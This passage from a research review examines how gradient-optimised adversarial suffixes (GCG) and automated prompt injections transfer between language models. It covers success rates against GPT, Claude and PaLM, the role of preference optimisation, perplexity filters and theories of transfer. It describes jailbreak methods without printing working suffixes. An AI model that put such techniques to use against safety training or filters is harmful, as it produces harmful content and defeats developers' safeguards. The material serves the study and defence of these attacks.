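AutoPrompt did as well as GCG at finding universal suffixes for Vicuna when it had the same target and training requests. GCG had a large advantage on Llama-2, but the suffixes in the main transfer experiment all came from Vicuna and a similar family of models. Zou and colleagues compared the two searches only on source models, so it is unclear whether GCG's wider choice of positions improved transfer or whether AutoPrompt suffixes would have transferred equally well.

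### Why the source models need the same tokenizer and the target does not

At each position in the suffix, the search scores every token in the vocabulary. For model $m$ and token $v$, the score is

$$s_m(v) = \big(\mathbf{e}^{(m)}_v\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}^{(m)}_i}\mathcal{L}_m$$

where $\mathbf{e}^{(m)}_v$ and $\mathbf{e}^{(m)}_i$ are the model's own vectors for $v$ and for the current token at position $i$. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, this is the 2019 estimate of how much a swap would change the loss.

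Adding the gradients of two models makes sense only if the models share an embedding space. Otherwise, their vectors may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the same coordinate can represent different things. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues could average gradients because both source models used GloVe vectors. The score $s_m(v)$, however, is a single number for a single token, so if two models have the same list of tokens, the program can add their scores token by token.

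Suppose one token is estimated to lower the first model's loss by 0.9 but raise the second model's by 0.3, while another token is estimated to lower both losses by 0.4. A search using only the first model would favour the first token. The joint search adds the reductions across models, so it favours the second token, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6. Zou and colleagues also limit the size of each gradient before adding it to the total, which should keep any one model or request from dominating.

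The entries no longer match when the models use different tokenizers. The five-hundredth token might be a whole word for one model and a punctuation mark for another, and some tokens would have no counterpart.

This restriction applies only to the search. The finished suffix is an ordinary string, so anyone can test it on a model with a different tokenizer. That tokenizer will split the string differently, which may weaken its effect.

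Soft prompts are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. They are easier to optimize than text triggers because a program can adjust them gradually. In the fact-completion tests of Rakotonirina and colleagues, soft prompts averaged 43.4% accuracy on the models they came from, compared with 32.6% for AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues also found soft-prompt attacks on chat models easy to construct. But public interfaces accept text, not vectors, and a vector from one model's embedding space has no fixed meaning in another's. Triggers found by searching over tokens are text, so they can be entered into a proprietary model.

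### The transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes on the same 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, with different random seeds. The third came from a search on those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. Vicuna and Guanaco are both open chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, so they share a tokenizer. The researchers then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests from AdvBench, a dataset they had created for the study by having an uncensored language model extend their hand-written examples.

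The targets included five proprietary models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 (the "instant" version) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2. The table compares this design with the 2019 experiments on classification and question answering.

| Feature | Wallace and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Gradients rank token swaps, then the model tests the best | The same, with candidates from all positions |
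| Source models | One model, or two with GloVe vectors | Two or four chat models with one tokenizer |
| Access to targets | Black-box | Black-box |
| Training data | Same dataset for source and target | Different datasets, undisclosed for proprietary models |
| Behavior under attack | Performance on a task | Refusal learned in safety training |
| Other defences | None | Possible filters around the model |

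The gradient search, the source ensembles and the black-box tests thus date from 2019. Transfer is harder to explain under the new conditions because the source and target models share no labelled dataset like SNLI, whose artifacts could partly account for it. But the models' training was not entirely independent. All of them learned from large amounts of web text, and Zou and colleagues suspect that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped the suffixes found with Vicuna work on OpenAI's models.

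The definition of success also became looser than the exact match required for SQuAD. An attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfil the request, even if its answer was inaccurate or useless. Deciding whether an attempt was reasonable sometimes required human judgement. The table gives success rates on the 388 test requests, in percent.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
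|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

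On GPT-4, the better Vicuna suffix raised the success rate from 8.0% to 34.5%, a ΔASR of 26.5 points. Some suffixes contained readable fragments that asked for an affirmative opening, which any model trained to follow instructions might obey. A plain instruction to open that way is a useful control, much like placing the planted answer alone before a SQuAD passage. It succeeded on only 13.1% of requests on GPT-4 and on none with Claude 1 or PaLM-2, so the optimized tokens must have had some further effect. The experiment has no control with random tokens of the same length, which would show whether clutter after a request is enough to disrupt some refusals.

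No suffix was best on every target. Including Guanaco in the search coincided with a rise in attack success rate from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and a fall from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Joining the three suffixes greatly raised the rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues found that the long string often confused GPT-4, which asked for clarification instead of answering.

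The evidence that the extra source models caused the gain on Claude 1 is weak, because it comes from a single suffix and luck could explain part of the gain. The comparison slightly favours the Vicuna-only searches, though, because they produced two suffixes to choose from.

Zou and colleagues also report success rates close to 100% on several open models not used in the search, though later attempts to reproduce the transfer have had mixed results. On one open target, Pythia-12B, the plain instruction also succeeded almost every time, so the suffixes could add little. The rates for open models are also hard to interpret exactly, because the paper describes them as the maximum over three suffixes in the text but as an average in the chart's caption.

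### How counting rules affect the headline figures

The last row of the table counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. This is a reasonable measure of risk, because a real attacker could try several suffixes. But it is not the success rate of any one trigger, and adding suffixes can raise a model's score but never lower it. The row for the Vicuna suffixes also depends on a choice made after the test, because Zou and colleagues report the better of two suffixes for each target, which may not always be the same one.

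A fair baseline for the last row would give the model four harmless variations of each request. The table has only two baselines, and the paper doesn't give the share of requests that succeeded under at least one of them. On GPT-4, that share could be at most 21.1%, the sum of the two baselines' success rates. The combined result of 46.9% is well above that, but it comes from four attempts instead of two.

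The combined figure also shows that the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. The three individual rates known for GPT-4 are 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If each suffix had succeeded independently of the others, at least one of the three would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual combined rate was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix. Some requests were probably easier to get past GPT-4's refusal training, whichever suffix followed them.

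The researchers scored attacks on PaLM-2 more generously than attacks on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. They used settings meant to make those models' answers deterministic, but kept PaLM-2's default random sampling, which they had found more likely to produce harmful answers. They drew eight answers per prompt from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them was harmful. A model that gave a harmful answer 5% of the time, independently at each draw, would give at least one in eight draws about 34% of the time, close to the 31.7% and 36.1% in the table. With four suffixes, PaLM-2 could have up to 32 chances to give a harmful answer to each request, so its 66.0% does not show that it was easier to attack than GPT-4, at 46.9%.

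The suffixes had some effect on PaLM-2, since both baselines, presumably measured under the same rule, are zero. The size of the effect on a single answer is unknown.

Even by the most generous count, the suffixes worked on Claude 2 for only eight of 388 requests (2.1%). Claude 2 may have refused more reliably than the other models, but something outside the model could also explain the result. Zou and colleagues noticed what seemed to be a filter in Claude's chat interface that screened requests before they reached the model, although the programming interface didn't have it. When a system has such a filter, an attack can fail because the suffix didn't transfer or because the request never reached the model. The paper includes an example of Claude 2 answering a harmful request, but the researchers had to prepare the conversation by hand before using a suffix.

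### Conflicting figures in the paper

Zou and colleagues give more than one success rate for the same experiment. They report 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in their overview of the results, but 86.6% and 46.9% in the results table. In the introduction, they report rates of up to 84% for the two models. All of these figures remain in the December 2023 revision. The GPT-4 rates in the overview and the table differ by 26 of the 388 requests, and only the rate in the overview is above half.

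The table's figures are preferable because they come with results for each suffix and an explicit counting rule. The overview also misleadingly attributes the high rates to attacks optimized on the two Vicuna models, but the better Vicuna suffix reached only about 34% on each OpenAI model. The higher rates in the table required the Guanaco models as well, and counted an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked. The introduction names three source models, but the description of the experiment lists four.

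### Longer optimization can reduce transfer

During the search on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, Zou and colleagues also tracked how well the unfinished suffix worked on black-box models. In the first half of the run, the loss on the source models fell steeply and the success rate on the black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting to the source models.

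The 2019 question-answering triggers had also overfitted to their source model. Using four source models did not prevent the problem in 2023, perhaps because the four were so similar. The main experiment used the suffixes with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so earlier versions of them might have transferred better. But the loss on the source models can't be used to decide when to stop, since it was still low while transfer got worse. Finding the best stopping point requires testing suffixes on a model outside the search, preferably not the target itself.

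## How reliably do optimized suffixes transfer between language models?

Zou and colleagues tested only three suffixes on proprietary models, one or two optimized on each set of source models. Their results show that some suffixes transfer, but not how often a new search would find one that does. Meade and colleagues ran the search three times for each set of source models and tested the resulting triggers on 13 open models. They found that transfer was inconsistent, and that models trained with preference optimization resisted it almost completely. Their paper's original title said that universal triggers "are not universal", but they have since changed it.

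### Nine triggers from the 2023 source models

The first experiment used three source ensembles from the 2023 study: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models together, and the two Vicuna models with the two Guanaco models. Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times on each ensemble, producing nine triggers of 20 tokens each. Every run used the same 25 harmful instructions, drawn from a more varied subset of AdvBench because the full set is repetitive (25 of its instructions mention bombs). They then gave these instructions to each target model with and without the trigger, and used Llama-Guard to classify the answers as harmful or harmless.

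Triggers from two of the three ensembles had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and triggers from the Vicuna-only ensembles had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean ΔASR was zero. Because ΔASR can't be negative, this means that no trigger raised the rate of harmful answers on those three models. The test conditions favoured the triggers, since the search had optimized them on the same instructions.

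Nine triggers are a small sample. If 28% of such triggers worked on Llama2-7B-Chat, nine independent searches would all fail about one time in twenty, so the experiment makes frequent transfer unlikely but can't rule out occasional transfer. It may also slightly understate how well GCG triggers transfer, because it used the lowest-loss version of each trigger, and Zou and colleagues had seen transfer get worse late in a search.

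Meade and colleagues claim that GCG doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer to preference-optimized models, where "reliably" means in most runs. They also claim that triggers from one source ensemble don't transfer consistently, meaning to most other models. They say they are not claiming that no trigger transfers to preference-optimized models. By their definition, a search that works one time in four is unreliable, but it may still be good enough for an attacker who can run it several times.

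Meade and colleagues disagree with the 2023 study even though they reproduced much of it. When they followed the original setup more closely, using its 388 test requests, they got similar success rates on four open models, including MPT-7B-Chat, which was not used in the search. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The main difference is that they also tested open models trained with preference optimization.

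Large differences between targets had already appeared in 2023, when Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon-7B-Instruct, 12% on MPT-7B-Chat and 4% on ChatGLM-6B. These rates include any harmful answers the models would have given without the suffix. In tests by Meade and colleagues, MPT-7B-Chat answered 12% of AdvBench instructions harmfully with no trigger, so the suffix may have added little or nothing on that model, though the two tests differ in other ways.

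### Triggers that fail on their own source

Meade and colleagues also ran the search on six preference-optimized models, separately and in three pairs, to test whether triggers made on Vicuna are too weak for models with stronger safety training. The resulting triggers did not transfer consistently either. They failed to transfer in either direction even between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, two sizes of the same model with the same tokenizer.

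This second experiment is a weaker test of transfer than it seems, because many of the triggers barely worked on the models they came from. On Llama2-13B-Chat, its own three triggers had an average ΔASR of 4 points. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on 3 of the 25 instructions. A trigger that fails on its source model can't show whether successful triggers transfer. The attempt to combine the two Llama2 models had the same problem, since two of its three triggers failed on both.

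Transfer from the 7B model to the 13B model is more informative, because GCG did find some effective triggers for the 7B model. Meade and colleagues also stopped every search after 24 hours, and some searches on preference-optimized models had made no visible progress by then. Longer searches might have found stronger triggers, though they argue that 24 hours is already longer than an average attacker could run a search.

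### Does preference optimization cause the resistance?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization trains it on comparisons between answers to make it more likely to produce the preferred kind. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Of the 13 models, the Gemma, Llama2 and Starling models were trained for safety with preference optimization.

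To examine the difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned several models and compared them with existing ones. The table shows how often seven models gave harmful answers without a trigger, averaged over five sets of unsafe instructions.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimization | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% |
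| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning on 20,000 general and 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on answers that a base model wrote under human guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on a larger chat model's answers | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Fine-tuning on larger chat models' answers | 20.4% |

The fine-tuned models DistilLlama2 and Saferpaca look about as safe as the preference-optimized models when no trigger is present. But GCG succeeded on them within the first few steps, and the finished triggers produced more harmful answers from them than from Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β.

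Transfer followed the same pattern. For each target, Meade and colleagues picked the most successful of 21 source ensembles. Even the best ensemble had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, while those picked for Koala and Saferpaca worked well. Picking the best of 21 exaggerates how vulnerable Koala would be to a typical ensemble, but it makes the two failures more convincing.

The comparison rules out some explanations other than preference optimization. DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign started from the same base model as Llama2-7B-Chat, so the base model can't explain why they were easier to attack. DistilLlama2 is the strongest evidence, because it learned to refuse unsafe requests by copying Llama2-7B-Chat's answers but did not acquire that model's resistance to triggers.

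However, the training data also differed. DistilLlama2 was trained with one pass over ordinary single-turn conversations, while Llama2-7B-Chat was trained specifically for safety. Training on a larger or more varied set of harmful requests might produce resistance even without comparisons between answers. To separate the effect of the data from that of the comparisons, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same requests, some with only the preferred answers and others with both preferred and rejected answers.

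System messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also complicate the comparison of all 13 models. Llama2, Starling and OpenChat received one against giving harmful answers, while Vicuna and Guanaco received a neutral one. The cautious message may have helped OpenChat-3.5-7B, which resisted transferred triggers in some tests despite having no preference optimization for safety. Starling was built on OpenChat, so it may owe part of its resistance to OpenChat rather than to preference optimization. System messages can't fully explain the differences between models, though, because Gemma resisted without one, and the three models fine-tuned from Llama2 were vulnerable despite being trained with the cautious one.

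Preference optimization alone also doesn't reliably prevent transfer. OpenAI used it for GPT-3.5, yet suffixes from Vicuna transferred to that model in both the 2023 study and the later reproduction. The evidence supports a link between thorough safety training and resistance to GCG, but it doesn't show that preference optimization in particular causes that resistance.

### How the judge changes the success rate

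Zou and colleagues counted an attack on an open model as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This test can produce both false positives and false negatives. In an example from Meade and colleagues, Starling-7B-β is asked how to steal from a shop and instead offers a guide to avoiding theft. The printed part of the answer contains no phrase from the list, so the test would probably count it as a success. The list also includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that contains it would count as a refusal.

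A classifier such as Llama-Guard avoids these errors, but it doesn't check whether the answer is accurate or relevant to the request. Meade and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens, which may be too short to show whether a model that begins by agreeing will go on to help. They used the refusal-phrase judge when they reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5, so that result is weaker evidence of harmful answers than one judged by Llama-Guard would be.

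*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that exploits this weakness. It trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to make a model harder to attack with suffixes. The training partly aims to make the model give harmless answers instead of refusing, so that an attacker's program stops too early. For one attack on the defended Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B models, every answer that did not look like a refusal was harmless, but a refusal-phrase judge would have counted all of these answers as successful attacks.

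### One experiment with several success rates

Measured success can depend as much on the choice of suffix as on the judge. To check their implementation, Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 test in which Llama-2-7B-Chat is both source and target. They optimized three triggers and used the original refusal-phrase judge. The table compares their success rates with the 2023 rates, in percent.

| Result | Requests used in the search | New requests |
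|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Meade and colleagues, best of three triggers | 84.6 | 59.7 |
| Meade and colleagues, mean of three triggers | 50.0 | 38.0 |

On the requests used in the search, the best trigger nearly matches the original result, but the mean for all three triggers is 50.0%, so the other two averaged only about 33%. On new requests, the best trigger succeeded 59.7% of the time and the other two averaged about 27%. With the same model, requests and judge, the success rate on new requests could therefore be reported as 60% for the best trigger or 38% for the mean of all three.

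The success rate on new requests could be higher, from 59.7% to 100%, if a request counted as a success when any of the three triggers worked, as in the combined 2023 figures. The paper doesn't report that rate.

The mean estimates how well the next search is likely to do, and the best of three shows what an attacker could achieve by running three searches and keeping the strongest trigger. To choose the trigger that transfers best, the attacker also needs access to the target or a good substitute for it.

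Rules about what counts as a success can have an even larger effect. Du and colleagues report that their defence reduces the average success rate to below 0.01%, but their results table gives it as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%. They also treat a harmful answer as a failed attack if the suffix contains one of 100 rare tokens that the adapter steers the search towards, because a defender could trace such a suffix. Of 1,500 attacks on the defended models, 124 (about 8%) produced harmful answers, and 109 of those used traceable suffixes. The defence still helped a great deal, since the undefended models gave harmful answers in 53% of attacks.

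### Transfer among newer models

Du and colleagues also measured transfer from three undefended open models to seven other models. On 100 harmful requests, they used an attack newer than GCG that was designed to make suffixes transfer better. GPT-4o scored the answers, and a score above 5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent, with each source model's own rate in the first row.

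| Target | Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffixes from LLaMA-3-8B | Suffixes from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 89 | 38 | 81 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen2-14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Every transfer rate is 22% or lower, except those on Yi-1.5-9B. The table has no rates without a suffix, so Yi's rates could be high partly because it refuses less often to begin with. For the same reason, the rates of 4% to 10% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B don't clearly contradict the zeros that Meade and colleagues found for these two model families. The paper also describes a suffix as optimized for one particular request, so these rates measure transfer between models, not universality.

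LLaMA-3-8B was by far the hardest source model to attack, but its suffixes transferred best. They succeeded on an average of 18% of requests across the seven targets, compared with 10% for suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B and 10% for those from Vicuna-13B. LLaMA-3-8B's suffixes also kept nearly half of their success rate on the source model, while those from the other two kept about an eighth or less.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry, in which suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to a less aligned Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. Qwen may simply be easier to fool, but a difference between targets can't explain the results in the table, where suffixes from all three source models were tested on the same seven targets. A suffix that overcomes a model's stronger resistance may depend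 less on that model's quirks. With only three source models, however, some other feature of LLaMA-3-8B could be responsible.

Transfer was not helped much when both models came from the same family. Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B worked on only 3% of requests to Qwen2-14B, while suffixes from LLaMA-3-8B worked on 16%. This fits the finding that triggers did not transfer between the two Llama2 models, although the Qwen models differ in generation as well as size.

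Du and colleagues found that no suffixes transferred from the undefended models to copies of the same models with the defensive adapters. The adapters change only a small number of weights, so this would be surprising if they came from ordinary fine-tuning. But they were trained specifically to block suffix searches, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning a model for another purpose would stop suffixes from transferring.

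The defence could make suffixes more effective against other models. Suffixes optimized on the defended Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded on 51% of requests to Yi-1.5-9B, twice the rate of those optimized on the undefended version. But for suffixes optimized on LLaMA-3-8B, the defence lowered the success rate on Yi from 47% to 11%.

### Suffixes that make models reason for longer

Low transfer to a commercial chat model may reflect its refusal training or a safety filter. Testing suffixes with a goal unrelated to harmful content can reduce this problem. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used GCG to find suffixes that make models write longer answers to school mathematics problems. They targeted reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so a longer answer takes more computation to produce.

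The two source models were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, one based on LLaMA and the other on Qwen. Si and colleagues optimized a separate ten-token suffix for each of 50 problems, so these suffixes were not universal. The table shows the average length of the whole output in tokens and how much the suffixes changed it.

| Model | Length without suffix | Change with LLaMA suffixes | Change with Qwen suffixes |
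|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA version (source) | 839 | +1,235 | Not tested |
| Qwen version (source) | 479 | Not tested | +1,245 |
| o1-mini | 456 | +297 | +647 |
| o3-mini | 385 | +245 | +596 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,269 | −87 | +260 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,149 | −157 | +657 |

The Qwen suffixes lengthened the output of all four targets, and more than doubled it for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. The LLaMA suffixes also worked on the OpenAI models but not on DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points.

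Si and colleagues suspect that the Qwen suffixes did better on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B because these models share Qwen's tokenizer. But DeepSeek-R1 probably doesn't share it, since its vocabulary is a different size. A shared tokenizer also can't be necessary for transfer, because the Qwen suffixes had their largest relative effect on the OpenAI models, which use a different one. The Qwen suffixes had a larger effect on every target, so they may simply have been stronger.

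The experiment also did not test random suffixes on the four target models. Random suffixes did not lengthen either source model's output on these problems, but on a second set of problems they lengthened the Qwen version's output by 22%. The Qwen suffixes lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output by a similar amount, 20%, so any odd string might have had that effect. The increases of more than 140% on the OpenAI models are harder to explain that way.

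These results suggest that optimized tokens can affect proprietary models with different tokenizers, at least when the goal doesn't conflict with safety training. They don't show that the same models would be easy to push into harmful answers, because reasoning models already write out steps but are trained not to answer harmful requests.

### Proprietary models and the filters around them

Researchers usually reach a proprietary model through a service that may check requests and answers. Meade and colleagues say little about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly for this reason. They did not know what filters or system messages OpenAI used, or whether it had already defended against the published attacks.

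A simple filter could explain a complete failure to transfer. Jain and colleagues tested one based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They set the limit at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so the filter let all of them through. It blocked at least 99% of requests with a GCG suffix, because the suffixes were gibberish. It also blocked 6% of ordinary requests on average, which might discourage a company from using it alone.

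The most recent results on proprietary models come from a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as an incoming message. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied this attack on agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to optimize tokens before and after the hidden instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, for example by sending an email. A program checked for the action, so no judge had to interpret the agent's answer.

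GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was both source and target. Injections optimized on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Transfer between models of the same family succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time. Attacks therefore seem to lose effectiveness when they move from small open models to large proprietary ones, rather than whenever they move to a new model.

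Part of that barrier is that the targets also resist direct attacks. Hofer and colleagues tried an attack that rewrites the hidden instruction in ordinary language after seeing how the target responds, and it succeeded on GPT-5 in only about 5% of attempts. A transferred injection that works less than 2% of the time is therefore closer to what a direct attack can achieve than a comparison with Qwen3-4B would suggest.

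The reported success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. The paper reports that the direct attack succeeded on 30% of GPT-5 tasks when it had four attempts at each. Four attempts with a 5% success rate could succeed on at most 20% of tasks, so the two rounded figures must count attempts differently. Both describe the same attack, but a reader who saw only one of them could get a very different idea of how vulnerable GPT-5 is.

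These results don't measure whether suffixes still overcome refusals. An agent that sends an unwanted email has followed the wrong person's instruction, but the email itself may be harmless, and developers may train models separately to ignore such instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The proprietary models in all of these studies also date from 2025 or earlier. None of the studies tests a proprietary model without its filters, so even a success rate near zero shows only that the attack failed against the whole service. Only the developer, or a tester with special access, could run the same suffixes with the filters off.

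## Do similar internal representations explain transfer?

Chat models that share no labelled dataset can still share a weakness, so some researchers have looked for the cause of transfer inside the models. Each layer of a network turns a text into lists of numbers called activations, which form the model's internal representation of the text. If two models represent text in similar ways, a trigger that exploits one might also exploit the other. Most of the evidence for this idea is correlational, and much of it comes from reusing suffixes on different prompts to a single model.

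### Non-robust features and aligned gradients

Two general theories of transfer come from earlier work, mostly on images. The first, from the 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas and colleagues, concerns non-robust features. These are patterns that help a model predict the right label but that an attacker can alter without changing what a person would see in the input. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* summarizes the 2019 paper as finding that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which exposes them to the same attacks.

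The closest equivalent in text is a word like "nobody" in SNLI, which predicts a label even on new examples but is little evidence of whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. If the theory holds for text, triggers should transfer between models trained on similar data, whatever their architecture, and weaken when the data changes. Gibberish suffixes should also contain patterns that were informative somewhere in the training text. The web-page fragments in triggers for RoBERTa are a possible example, but there is no comparable evidence for suffixes that work on chat models.

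The second theory concerns gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who moves an input a short distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the source model's loss fastest. If the loss changes roughly in a straight line over that distance, the target model's loss rises by

$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta$$

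Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the source model's. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An attacker with full access to the target can raise the target's loss by 0.5. A source model with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with the target, so its attack raises the target's loss by 0.48. A source model with gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0, so its attack does not change the target's loss.

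Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is and how well the two gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add that it also depends on how much the source model's loss would change if the model had trained on a different sample of the same data. Complex models tend to have irregular losses, and a search can settle on an attack that works only because of one model's irregularities, so simpler models should make better sources. The researchers report that experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware confirmed this analysis. In the digit experiment, the source and target models trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, so the attacks could depend on similar data but not on shared examples.

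The 2019 trigger search uses the same linear approximation to rank token swaps. For text, gradient alignment would mean that the same swaps get similar scores in two models, which researchers could check even if the models have different embedding tables. The approximation is less reliable for text, though, because replacing a token is a large change to the input.

Two earlier results fit the prediction about complexity. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts made on larger models lost more accuracy when moved to other models. In tests by Du and colleagues, the suffixes that transferred best came from LLaMA-3-8B, the source model that was hardest to attack. But neither result is a proper test, because Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, and a model's size or safety training is not the same as its complexity.

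### Does a trigger resemble the text it produces?

Subhash and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for why some triggers make GPT-2 write offensive or false text. The trigger search may find tokens whose combined vector lies close to the vectors of the target text. The model would then continue as if it had read a meaningful passage of that kind instead of gibberish.

To test this, they compared the 2019 trigger for racist text with nine other groups of sentences, including the text used to optimize it, other racist sentences and sentences about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors from the last layer of GPT-2's smallest version, then compressed these averages with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The trigger lay closest to the racist sentences, including ones not used in the search. Triggers about vaccination and a flat Earth also lay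 near sentences on their topics, even ones that supported vaccination or rejected a flat Earth. Position in this space therefore seems to reflect topic more than opinion.

The test has no control for the ordinary words in each trigger. All three triggers contain words related to their topic, and those words alone might place the triggers near the right sentences. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the same words surrounded by random tokens. Subhash and colleagues also tried two other compression methods and presented the one that gave the most useful picture, though they warn that compression can mislead.

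Another of their experiments suggests that nearness to the right topic is not enough. They gave OPT-350M the four words of the 2019 trigger in all 24 possible orders. Only six orders still produced coherent racist text, although all 24 contained the same topical word.

All the distances came from one small model, so the study provides little evidence about transfer, which Subhash and colleagues call an open problem. The hypothesis could explain transfer only if a second model placed the same string near the same kind of text. That depends on whether different models organize text in similar ways.

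### Comparing the neighbours of harmless prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this similarity for 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is

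$$S(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

where $G_A$ is the set of all links from a prompt to one of its neighbours in model $A$, and $G_B$ is the same for model $B$. The formula divides the number of links found in both models by the number found in at least one.

An invented example with five prompts and one neighbour each shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
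|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Love poem | Song lyrics | Song lyrics |
| Song lyrics | Love poem | Wedding speech |
| Wedding speech | Song lyrics | Song lyrics |

Each model has five links, and four of them are the same in both. Together the models have six distinct links, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. This score is lower than the share of matching neighbours, which is 80% here. A score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the neighbours match.

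The score depends only on the neighbours, so rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not change it, and the score works for models whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. The prompts are harmless so that the result does not mainly reflect refusal training.

Angell and colleagues then tested 10,329 jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. These came from applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every input ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength was the average score of the source model's ten answers. The jailbreak succeeded on the target model if at least one of that model's ten answers scored 0.5 or more.

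For each pair of models, they calculated how often an input that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than an input that failed. A value of 0.5 means strength on the source doesn't predict success on the target, and a value of 1 means it separates successes from failures perfectly. High similarity was enough for good prediction in this sample but wasn't necessary, since no highly similar pair had a low value and some dissimilar pairs had high ones.

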